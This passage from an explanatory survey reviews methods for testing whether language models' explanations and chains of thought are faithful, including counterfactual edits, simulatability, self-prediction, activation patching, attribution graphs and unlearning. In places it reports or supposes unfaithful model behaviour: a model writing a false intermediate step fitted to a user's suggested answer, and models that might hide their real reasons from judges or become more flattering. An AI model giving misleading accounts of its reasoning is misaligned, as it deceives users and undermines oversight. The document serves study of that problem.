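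- Filler tokens: replace the chain with a row of dots.
- Paraphrasing: reword the start of the chain and let the model write the rest.

In the first three tests, an unchanged answer suggests that the model wasn't using the chain. But paraphrasing keeps the chain's meaning, so the answer should stay the same.

Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate the second method with a factorial. The model writes that 3! = 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, and the experimenter changes the 6 in the chain to an 8. If the final answer is still 6, the model fails the test. But a model that corrected the error would also fail, and most users would prefer that model.

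Parcalabescu and Frank also object that the test assumes the model needs its chain of thought to answer. Lanham and colleagues found that chains improved accuracy only slightly on their questions. A model that can label "The film was not bad" without a chain will give the same label whether its chain is intact or replaced with a row of dots.

Siegel and colleagues call an explanation causally faithful if the answer depends on it, and explanatorily faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached the answer. Corrupting the chain tests only causal faithfulness. The sentence "'not' reverses 'bad'" could accurately describe what the network did before it wrote a word, and deleting it would still leave the label unchanged. Outsiders also can't run this test when the developer keeps the raw chain hidden.

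### Edits too weak to matter

An unchanged answer is evidence against the explanation only if the edit should have changed the answer. For example, replacing "the film" with "the play" in a reasoning chain about our review alters the meaning but should not change the model's label.

Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, rate each edit by how far it interferes with the stated reasoning. The examples here are invented, for a chain that says "'not' reverses 'bad', so the review is positive":

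| Strength | Effect on the reasoning | Example of the altered step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None that matters | "not" negates "bad" |
| 1 | A small shift that leaves the answer supported | "not" partly reverses "bad" |
| 2 | Support for the answer weakens or disappears | It is unclear what "not" applies to |
| 3 | Support moves to another of the listed answers | "not" emphasises "bad" |

Gemini 3 Flash assigned the ratings. On 96 altered questions and 96 altered chains, its ratings correlated at 0.89 with those of a human annotator. The usual automatic measure, the distance between numerical representations of the two texts, had a correlation close to zero.

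Le and colleagues then rated the altered chains in 16 existing datasets, one for each combination of four sets of multiple-choice questions and four models. In every set of questions, more than half the edits had a strength of 0 or 1. For most models, fewer than 10% had a strength of 3. Researchers who had expected the answer to change each time had therefore often counted a reasonable response as a failure.

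All 16 datasets come from a single study by Tutek and colleagues (2025), whose main test made models unlearn individual reasoning steps. The four models have 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, and each edit altered only one step of a chain. Other researchers who falsify one step at a time have reason to check whether their edits are too weak, though the finding doesn't show that most edits in the field are.

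Once every edit has a rating, one can calculate the flip rate FR(*s*), the share of edits of strength *s* that change the answer. Le and colleagues use it to separate two properties that earlier tests did not distinguish. Responsive self-consistency is FR(3), which should be high, because a model that uses its stated reasoning should change its answer when that reasoning supports a different one. Robust self-consistency concerns FR(0), which should be low, because nothing relevant has changed.

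A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. When the researchers altered the question, nearly all the models were responsive, but FR(0) was often above 20%. The rating measures interference with the reasoning in the chain, so the answers counted in FR(0) changed for a reason the chain didn't give, or by chance. When the researchers altered the chain, FR(0) was tiny, but some models also ignored strong edits. On school science questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 changed its answer after 84% of the strong edits to the question and 29% of the strong edits to the chain.

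Subtracting FR(0) from FR(3) gives a single score, which can depend heavily on what the experimenter edits. On questions about sport, the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 96.0 points with altered chains and 12.6 with altered questions. Le and colleagues advise comparing models only under the same type of edit. Few edits to chains were strong, so the figures for strong chain edits are the least certain.

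An unresponsive model can badly distort the results. In Parcalabescu and Frank's experiments, GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, hardly ever changed its answer, however they altered the text. It therefore passed the planted-cue test 99% to 100% of the time on five tasks, and failed every time they cut its chain of thought short. Because both results come from this unresponsiveness, neither is evidence about its explanations.

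### Comparing inputs with CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure that doesn't depend on designing a good edit. CC-SHAP compares the parts of the prompt that influenced the answer with the parts that influenced the explanation, as Admoni and colleagues later did with faster attribution methods. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the Shapley value φⱼ of each input token *j* for the model's answer, by masking random sets of tokens.
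2. Divide each value by the sum of their sizes, *r*ⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|, so that answers and explanations are on the same scale.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results to get one number for each input token.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists. A score of 1 means that the answer and the explanation drew on the input in the same proportions.

Suppose the shares for "not", "bad" and "film" are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the label, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the rationale. The score is then (0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06) / 0.46 = 0.46. The rationale depends mostly on "film", which hardly affected the label.

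There is no pass mark, but Parcalabescu and Frank found low scores. They tested 11 open models, from GPT-2 to Falcon 40B, on 100 examples from each of five tasks, and the average scores ranged from −0.37 to 0.35. Models trained for chat mostly scored higher than their base versions, except in the Falcon family. Model size made no clear difference, whereas Siegel and colleagues found a trend with size when they tested many more models and examples.

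Parcalabescu and Frank found that CC-SHAP scores varied little across repeated runs, even though the models worded their explanations differently each time. They count this as an advantage over the other tests, but it can also be a weakness. If two explanations differ in content and get the same score, the measure isn't responding to that content.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank's main argument is that all these tests, including their own, measure consistency rather than faithfulness. A faithful explanation describes the internal computation, but the tests only compare outputs with one another or with the inputs that affected them. The network might produce the answer in one way and the explanation in quite another, and the two could still agree because training taught the model to imitate consistent people. A deceptive model could even give consistent explanations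 to hide what it was doing.

A pass is also provisional, because an untried edit might still expose an inconsistency. Parcalabescu and Frank compare the tests to a police officer who questions a suspect for hours, waiting for a contradiction. They would prefer something more like a lie detector, which picks up signals the suspect can't easily suppress. They conclude that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and that no one yet has a test of faithfulness itself.

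How much this limit matters depends on what the explanation claims. Altering the input is an intervention on the network, so if deleting "not" reverses the label, the computation did depend on "not", and a claim that it did has passed a fair test. The limit matters much more for claims about the model's method. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table, but then described carrying the one. That description also implied the correct sum for any other pair of numbers, so as long as the model kept adding correctly, changing the numbers could not have shown that the description was false. The same limit applies to simulatability, the measure of whether an observer can predict the model's answers from its explanation.

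Le and colleagues accept that passing such a test proves little about the inside of the model, but argue that if an explanation is inconsistent with the model's behaviour, the model must have reached its answer in some other way. This is right as long as the test was fair. The models in Fayyaz and colleagues' experiment that gave almost everything the same label failed without any fault in the explanation, as did the chains with harmless edits. But when a model says that it would predict low risk at a blood pressure of 110 and then predicts high risk, the explanation is at fault.

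Madsen and colleagues call negative results less informative than positive ones because they are asking what the model is able to do. One failed counterfactual doesn't show that the model can't write a good one, since another prompt might have succeeded. It does show that this counterfactual was wrong. They add that ordinary users can't tell which prompts work, so even one natural wording that produces false explanations is a serious problem.

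### Training models to pass

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that developers should train models to be more consistent. They use "self-consistency" more broadly, for any required relation between a model's outputs on related inputs. A model that changes its view to please the user is inconsistent in this sense, even if it never explains itself.

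Ordinary training scores each output separately. Pres and colleagues would add a term that scores outputs together:

maximise *L*(θ) + λ E[*c*]

*L*(θ) is the ordinary training objective for a model with weights θ, and λ sets the importance of consistency. The function *c* is 0 when a group of outputs is consistent and −1 when it isn't. To make the counterfactual test of a chain of thought part of training, the developer would alter the factors described as decisive in the chain, run the model on the new prompt, and set *c* to 0 only if the chain accounts for the difference between the two answers.

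A developer could remove an inconsistency between a model's explanation and its behaviour by changing either one. If a lender's model cites income but its decisions depend on postcodes, training could make it cite postcodes or make it decide by income. Pres and colleagues want to use both approaches, and expect each to make the other easier.

They also warn that a model's answers might become so cautious that none is specific enough to contradict, which is why they keep the ordinary objective in the formula. Consistency might also reduce accuracy somewhat on tasks that call for flexibility. They cite an experiment by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training increased flattery in models built to flatter users.

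Training a model on a test also makes the test unreliable as a measurement. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for mentioning inserted words could learn to repeat its whole input, and that even under the CCT it might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs. They worry more that a model could learn to explain itself faithfully except where the people judging it would disapprove of the real reason.

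## Tests of whether an explanation helps predict the model

Another way to test an explanation is to give it to an observer and ask them to predict the model's output on a new input. Suppose the observer knows that a model labelled "The film was not bad" positive, and has to predict its label for "The film was not good". An observer given the explanation "'not' reverses the word after it" would predict negative, while one given "short texts about films are usually praise" would predict positive. Running the model on the second review shows which explanation led to the correct prediction.

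Simulatability is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. The observer can be a person or another language model. Observers often predict correctly without an explanation, so the experimenter needs to measure their accuracy with and without it. The difference between the two accuracies is the simulatability gain.

A gain of six percentage points means more when there was little room to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible. They call the result normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

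NSG = (*A*with − *A*without) / (1 − *A*without)

where *A* is the observer's accuracy. If explanations raise accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so they close 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. A rise from 0.50 to 0.56 closes only 12%. A negative score means that the observer did worse with the explanations. The score is unreliable when observers are nearly perfect to begin with. At a starting accuracy of 0.98, one more correct prediction in a hundred gives an NSG of 0.50.

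### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of cases

Mayne and colleagues wanted a test that would keep working as models improve. Newer models mostly ignore planted cues, which leaves the planted-cue test with little to detect. Their test has five steps:

1. The model under test reads a case, such as a description of a patient, gives one of two possible answers and explains it. The order of answer and explanation varies at random.
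2. The researchers choose a related case.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first case, the answer and the related case, and predicts how the first model will answer the related case.
4. The predictor does this again with the explanation.
5. The first model answers the related case, and the researchers score both predictions.

Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. To avoid impossible cases, they paired existing records from these datasets that differ in at most two features. When they tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. The seventh dataset contains dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups.

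Explanations helped the five predictors, on average, with all 18 models. The NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, so the best explanations removed about a third of the prediction errors. The table gives some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
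| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Scores rose steadily with model size among the Qwen 3 models but not among the commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5.

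Part of the gain came from fewer false predictions that the answer would change. In cases where the answer stayed the same, the predictors made this error 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% with one. The two strongest predictors made it less often and gained only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. Their accuracy figures imply an NSG of about 23%, against 33% to 36% for the weaker three. A predictor that always repeated the first answer would never make this error and would be a useful extra baseline.

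Rewording the model's role in the prompt had little effect on the average NSG. On three of the datasets, Mayne and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 three versions of its role, for example "medical diagnosis assistant", "physician" and "cardiologist". The NSGs were 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%, with overlapping confidence intervals. As with the counterfactual studies, similar averages don't show that the individual explanations were stable.

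The NSG varied much more by subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored −30.4%, meaning its explanations made its choices clearly harder to predict.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation was that the numbers were equal and it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it made the car swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

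The label "highly misleading" is too strong for some of these cases. The definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right before it read the explanation, so it includes cases that were just hard to predict. Some of the errors come from run-to-run variation in the model's answers. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always chose the answer the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 gives most often would reach an NSG of 77.8%. The measured score was 35.6%, so this variation accounts for some of the shortfall but not most of it.

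Hidden social bias doesn't seem to be the main cause of misleading explanations either. In the income task, they were more common when the related case differed in education level or occupation, but not when it differed in race, sex or age. The models may be bad at describing how they use the most relevant facts.

### People and model judges

All the predictors in that experiment were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth also tested 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then predicted it again after seeing GPT-4's explanation.

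Hong and Roth made the follow-up questions in seven ways. Language models wrote three of the sets freely. The other four made a particular kind of change, such as replacing "Do all birds fly?" with "Do some birds fly?". Each row of the table covers 100 predictions:

| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
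| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Changes an assumption | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Adds context | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Replaces a key term | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Changes a quantity | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Overall accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and an NSG of about 5%. With only 100 predictions per row, the differences between rows could easily be due to chance. But a researcher who had used only the questions written by language models would have found no benefit.

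The participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. Some explanations led people to abandon a correct prediction. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges, and explanations appeared to help these judges far more. The weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 0.30 on average and the stronger judge's by about 0.15. The two judges gained most on different follow-up questions. The stronger judge had less room to improve on questions with added context, because it already scored 0.627 on them without an explanation.

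These gains are probably inflated. Without an explanation, the weaker judge scored only 0.405 on the same questions, below the roughly 0.5 expected from random yes-or-no guessing. The judges could decline to predict, and the scoring apparently counted this as an error, so an explanation could raise a judge's accuracy just by getting it to guess. The judge's predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered, so model judges are a poor substitute for human readers here.

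### Attributions put into words

Observers can also use attribution scores that have been turned into sentences. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared such sentences with the models' own explanations. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about encyclopedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions. The attribution method, which is related to SHAP, scored the passage's sentences and words, and a template presented the highest-scoring ones, as in "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

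| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Post hoc rationale | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Highest-scoring sentence, reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Highest-scoring word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The prompt that Hong and Roth print for the judge contains the two questions and the model's answer, but not the passage. An explanation that quotes the passage therefore gives the judge facts it needs to answer the second question, even if the explanation is wrong about the model. For this reason, the results don't establish that a chain of thought reveals how a model works and a post hoc rationale doesn't.

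One of their examples fits this reading. The judge had to predict a model's answer to "When was the Office of Eastern Medicine founded?" and guessed 1890 when it had no explanation. When it saw the chain of thought, which mentioned that the passage described only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would find the question unanswerable.

The attribution scores helped, since for the Llama model the highest-scoring sentence raised accuracy by 16.9 points and a randomly chosen sentence raised it by 4.5. But a fair comparison would give the judge the passage in both conditions. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the gain from the highest-scoring sentence fell to 3.9 points, while the gain from the chain of thought was still 17.9 points.

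Mayne and colleagues found the opposite order for the Qwen 3 models. The explanations in the models' replies helped predict their behavior more than their raw chains of thought, which were more than five times as long. The predictors in this study already had the full description of the case, so they did not need the explanation to supply a missing passage.

### Asking a model to predict itself

The model itself can also be the observer. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models questions about their own behaviour, then ran the models to check their answers. The main benchmark has nine tasks. In some, the model predicts whether an edit will change its answer, how likely a change is, or which of three edits is most likely to cause one. In others, it writes an edit that should change its answer, or estimates how often its replies will have a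 certain feature.

In one problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times that, so the correct answer, their combined weight, is 623 pounds. Zeng and colleagues added a note that Alex's recorded weight was 497 pounds, one pound less than the correct figure. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine runs out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When asked beforehand, both models had wrongly predicted that the note wouldn't change their answer because they would rely on the stated relationship, as a careful solver would.

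In another task, the model has to say which part of a prompt most influences its answer. The researchers divide the prompt into three parts, remove each in turn and see which removal changes the answer most often. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to work out how many hours two people would need for a jigsaw puzzle, with an added instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. It ignored the instruction and answered "1" in all five runs. Removing the instruction did not affect the answer, but removing the request for hours changed it in every run, usually to 60. Opus still named the instruction as the most influential part, so a user who relied on that explanation to change the answer would have edited the wrong sentence.

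On average, six recent commercial models chose an acceptable part 81% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds because, by default, the benchmark runs each version of the prompt once and accepts any part that ties for first place. If no removal changes the answer, all three parts tie and any choice counts as correct.

Zeng and colleagues measure a model's skill by subtracting the score of a simple guess from the model's score, which gives a number from −1 to 1. The subtraction removes credit that a model could earn without any self-knowledge. If edits change only 5% of its answers, for instance, always predicting "no change" scores 0.95. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. Much of that average came from two tasks, writing an edit and predicting a full reply, for which the simple guess scores zero.

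Rewording the questions changed the average score across five tasks by at most 0.02, so the original wording doesn't explain the poor results.

The researchers generated questions from about 100 other datasets and used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct predictions about themselves. This raised average skill in a Llama, a Qwen and a gpt-oss model. Training on one task often improved performance on others, though unevenly. Training the models to copy correct answers did not carry over reliably to new tasks.

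### Self-knowledge or general knowledge

A model could predict its own behavior well because it has some access to its own states, or because it has learned how language models usually behave. To distinguish between these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If any sensible explanation worked as well, the predictors should have been equally accurate with the replacements.

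The predictors did slightly worse when given another model's explanation. The NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3, with the other families in between. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon resign, but GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. When asked what the model would predict for a related employee with more education and longer service, all five predictors were right if given the model's own explanation and wrong if given the other model's.

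The experiment by Mayne and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, which outsiders cannot get from the models' answers. The outside models were explaining their own answers and had no chance to study how the tested model answered other cases. An outsider that had seen hundreds of those answers might have explained the tested model better than the model itself did.

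The advantage also has more ordinary possible explanations. In their summary of the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may have learned facts about themselves during training. In some trials, the model also gave its explanation before its answer, so the explanation could have influenced the answer and been useful even if the model had no insight into its own states.

Zeng and colleagues found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own behaviour. After training, a Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model could. In one task, however, Qwen and gpt-oss each had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. The two papers are compatible if self-knowledge gives a model a small advantage that a more capable model could overcome.

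How much an explanation helps predictors matters more for judging it than where that help comes from. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, another model's explanation preserved 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictors was not specific to the model under test.

### Predicting an answer without describing its cause

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers just because it states a sensible rule that the model happens to follow. The rule "Older patients with chest pain are at higher risk" will predict many models' answers, however those models produce them. An NSG of 1 would show only that observers could predict the model perfectly on the cases in the test, though Mayne and colleagues describe such a score as "perfectly faithful".

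A false explanation can still predict a model's decisions, and using realistic cases can make this problem worse. Suppose a lender's model decides by postcode but attributes its decisions to income. If richer and poorer applicants mostly live in different postcodes, the false explanation will predict the decisions well. To expose it, the experimenter needs pairs of applicants who differ in income or postcode but not both, even if such applicants are rare.

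A true explanation can also fail the test. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". If so, the explanation was faithful but couldn't help anyone predict the next choice. In a comparison of faithfulness metrics, a simulatability metric was also poor at distinguishing faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

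Most users need predictions more than they need a description of the network. A doctor wants to know whether the model would still find no heart disease if the patient were ten years older. A loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would change the decision. An explanation that leads them to the right expectation is enough for them, whichever activations were involved. Mayne and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP are also built to predict a model's behaviour near a given input.

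This is a good reason to measure simulatability, but current explanations often fall short of the standard it sets. Even the best explanations in the 18-model experiment removed only about a third of the predictors' errors, and the people in Hong and Roth's January study became much more confident but hardly improved. A good average also does little to rule out a rare failure. Someone with a specific question should run the model on the altered input if they can, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise for attribution scores.

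## Tests that intervene inside the model

To check an explanation like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1, researchers have to look inside the network. They turn the explanation into a prediction about the internal computation, such as "by this layer, the model has combined 'not' with 'bad'". Then they change something inside the network to see whether the prediction holds.

### Activation patching

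Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for "The film was not bad" and 0.1 for "The film was very bad". (These numbers are invented.) The experimenter then does the following:

1. Run the model on the first review and store its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on the second review, but at one layer and one word position, overwrite the activations with the stored ones.
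3. Let the rest of the network continue, and read off the new probability.

The restoration score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

*R* = (*P*patched − *P*second) / (*P*clean − *P*second)

If copying the activations at "bad" from a middle layer raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.55, then *R* = 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75.

The reviews differ only in their fourth word, so any difference in the activations at "bad" must come from "not" or "very". A high score there would support the rationale "'not' reverses 'bad'", because it would mean that "not" had already changed how the network represents "bad". A score near zero at "bad" in every layer would count against the rationale, but not decisively, because the network might combine the two words later, at the position where it computes the answer. A rationale in English doesn't specify a layer or position, so the experimenter has to try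 many.

Patching can also show where a change of wording takes effect. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, had four open models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters rate their agreement with 239 policy statements from 1 to 7. Rewriting the statements without changing their meaning, for example into the passive voice, typically shifted the smallest Gemma model's rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points. Sampling alone shifted it by 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers then copied activations from the original statement into the run on the rewritten one, at the last position of the prompt. Copying activations at middle-to-late layers restored the original ratings best.

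Part of that result is unavoidable because the model computes its answer from the last layer at that position, so copying those values reproduces the original answer whatever happened earlier. The results for the middle layers are more informative. The experiment shows where in the model rewording affects an answer, but it doesn't test any explanation of why, since the models gave none.

### Features and attribution graphs

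Activations are hard to describe because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network to imitate part of each layer using features. A feature is a unit that stays inactive on most text and often responds to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas.

An attribution graph shows which features were active on a prompt and how they influenced each other and the answer. The strength of the arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is

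*A* = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the activity of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the weight of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Extra "error" nodes stand for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software prunes the graph. The default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group related features and name the groups.

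Because the graph describes the imitation, its arrows are only hypotheses about the real model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested such hypotheses on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

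This result supports the two-step explanation. If the model had only memorised an association between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state should have made no difference. But the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the explanation is true but incomplete.

An explanation gains much more support when an intervention produces the answer it predicts than when the answer merely changes, because almost any large disturbance can destroy the old answer. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried similar swaps on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with 2,450 pairs of US states. Interventions on randomly chosen features suppressed the original capital 83% of the time but produced the intended new one less than 5% of the time. Interventions on features that their software had linked to the two states suppressed the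 original capital 93% of the time and produced the new one 31% of the time. The 31% rose to 73% when they picked the best of seven combinations of features for each pair and tuned the strength of the intervention.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues first traced the sum in the bare form "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature did, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found two paths running side by side:

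- On the approximate path, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
- On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

Together the paths give 95, the only number ending in 5 within 5 of 92. The network doesn't need to carry a 1, because the approximate path supplies the tens digit.

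The researchers then asked the question in a chat, where the model answered 95 and described the school method. They traced that answer too and found the same features as before, so the change of prompt doesn't explain the mismatch between the model's description and the graph. The table compares the two.

| Step the model described | What the graph contains |
|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 15 | A lookup for 6 and 9, leading to "the sum ends in 5" |
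| Carry the 1 | No matching step |
| 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | An estimate of the whole sum, about 92 |

The description is roughly right about the last digit and wrong about the tens digit. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model developed the two paths from training on sums and separately learned to describe carrying from training on human explanations.

The graph shows no carrying step, but it is a pruned graph of an imitation of the network, so the network itself might still carry a 1. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. Replacing it with the lookup feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, so the feature does help to set the last digit. But 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1, so this swap cannot distinguish the school method from the two paths. A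 better test would be to replace the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 1 and 2 in the original sum. The school method would then give 83, because there would be nothing to carry, whereas the two paths would give 93.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced chains of thought. In one problem, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it did use the square root of 64. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had divided the suggested answer by 5.

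Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made 0.8 less likely. Changing the user's suggestion made the chain end at the new number, while in the square-root problem the model still reached the correct answer. Someone without access to the model's internals could have found the suggestion's influence with an ordinary planted-cue test. The graph also showed the arithmetic by which the suggestion produced the false step.

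### Removing the knowledge that a step states

If someone deletes "Iron conducts electricity" from a chain of thought, the model may still know that iron conducts electricity and use the fact anyway. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to remove the knowledge from the weights. Their test works as follows:

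1. The model answers a question directly and also with a chain of thought. The test uses only questions on which the two answers agree.
2. Software splits the chain into sentences.
3. Further training makes one sentence less probable while trying to leave everything else alone. It changes only one set of weights in each layer, a part of the network that seems to store facts.
4. The altered model answers the question again, without a chain.
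5. The experimenter restores the original weights and repeats the process for the next sentence.

The chain counts as faithful if removing any one sentence changes the answer.

The training in step 3 uses a method called negative preference optimization. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), which reuses the test, gives its loss as

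(2/β) E[log(1 + (*p*new / *p*old)^β)]

where *p*old and *p*new are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to the sentence, and β is a fixed setting. The loss falls as the sentence becomes less likely and levels off near zero, which limits the damage. A second term penalises changes to the model's predictions on sentences from other chains.

Tutek and colleagues tested four open models on up to 250 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. The table shows the percentage of chains that counted as faithful. The second figure in each cell comes from the older test in which the experimenter inserts a mistake into the chain.

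| Model | School science (ARC-Challenge) | Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | Sport | General knowledge (StrategyQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3 mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

Unlearning gave the higher figure in 12 of the 16 cases. Le and colleagues found that many of the inserted mistakes were too weak to change an answer, which may partly explain the difference.

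A changed answer is evidence that the model used what the sentence states. If the answer stays the same, that is much weaker evidence that the model didn't use it, because the training may have failed to remove the knowledge or the model may have had a second way to reach the same answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds.

The figures could also be too high, because the training sometimes changes answers by accident. The researchers tested for this by giving each altered model 20 other questions from the same dataset. On average, between 0.5% and 5% of those answers changed. Even a low rate per sentence adds up, because a chain has about five sentences and passes if any of them changes the answer. For Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, 4.3% of the other answers changed. If accidental changes happened independently for each sentence at that rate, about 20% of chains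 would pass by accident, compared with the 31% that did pass. For Llama 3.2 3B on OpenBookQA, the same calculation gives 18%, compared with an actual 69%. Accidental changes could therefore explain much of the weakest results but not the strongest.

The more the training reduced the probability of the sentences, the more often the answers changed, with a correlation of 0.935. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. But stronger training also does more damage to the model in general, which would produce the same correlation.

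After unlearning, the models' new chains often supported a different answer. Where the answer had changed both with and without a chain, GPT-4o mini classified the new chain as supporting a different answer from the old one in 67% to 94% of cases, so unlearning had evidently changed more than the choice of letter.

How much a sentence affected the models' answers was only weakly related to how important it looked to people. In a study of 100 examples, the drop in the answer's probability after unlearning the sentence had a correlation of just 0.15 with people's ratings of how well it supported the answer.

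A chain of thought can pass the unlearning test and still leave out something important. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the test to chains that had failed a planted-cue test, and argues that such chains can still be faithful. A chain can fail one test and pass the other because a model can rely on both the cue and the reasons it gives.

### Concepts behind the answer and the chain

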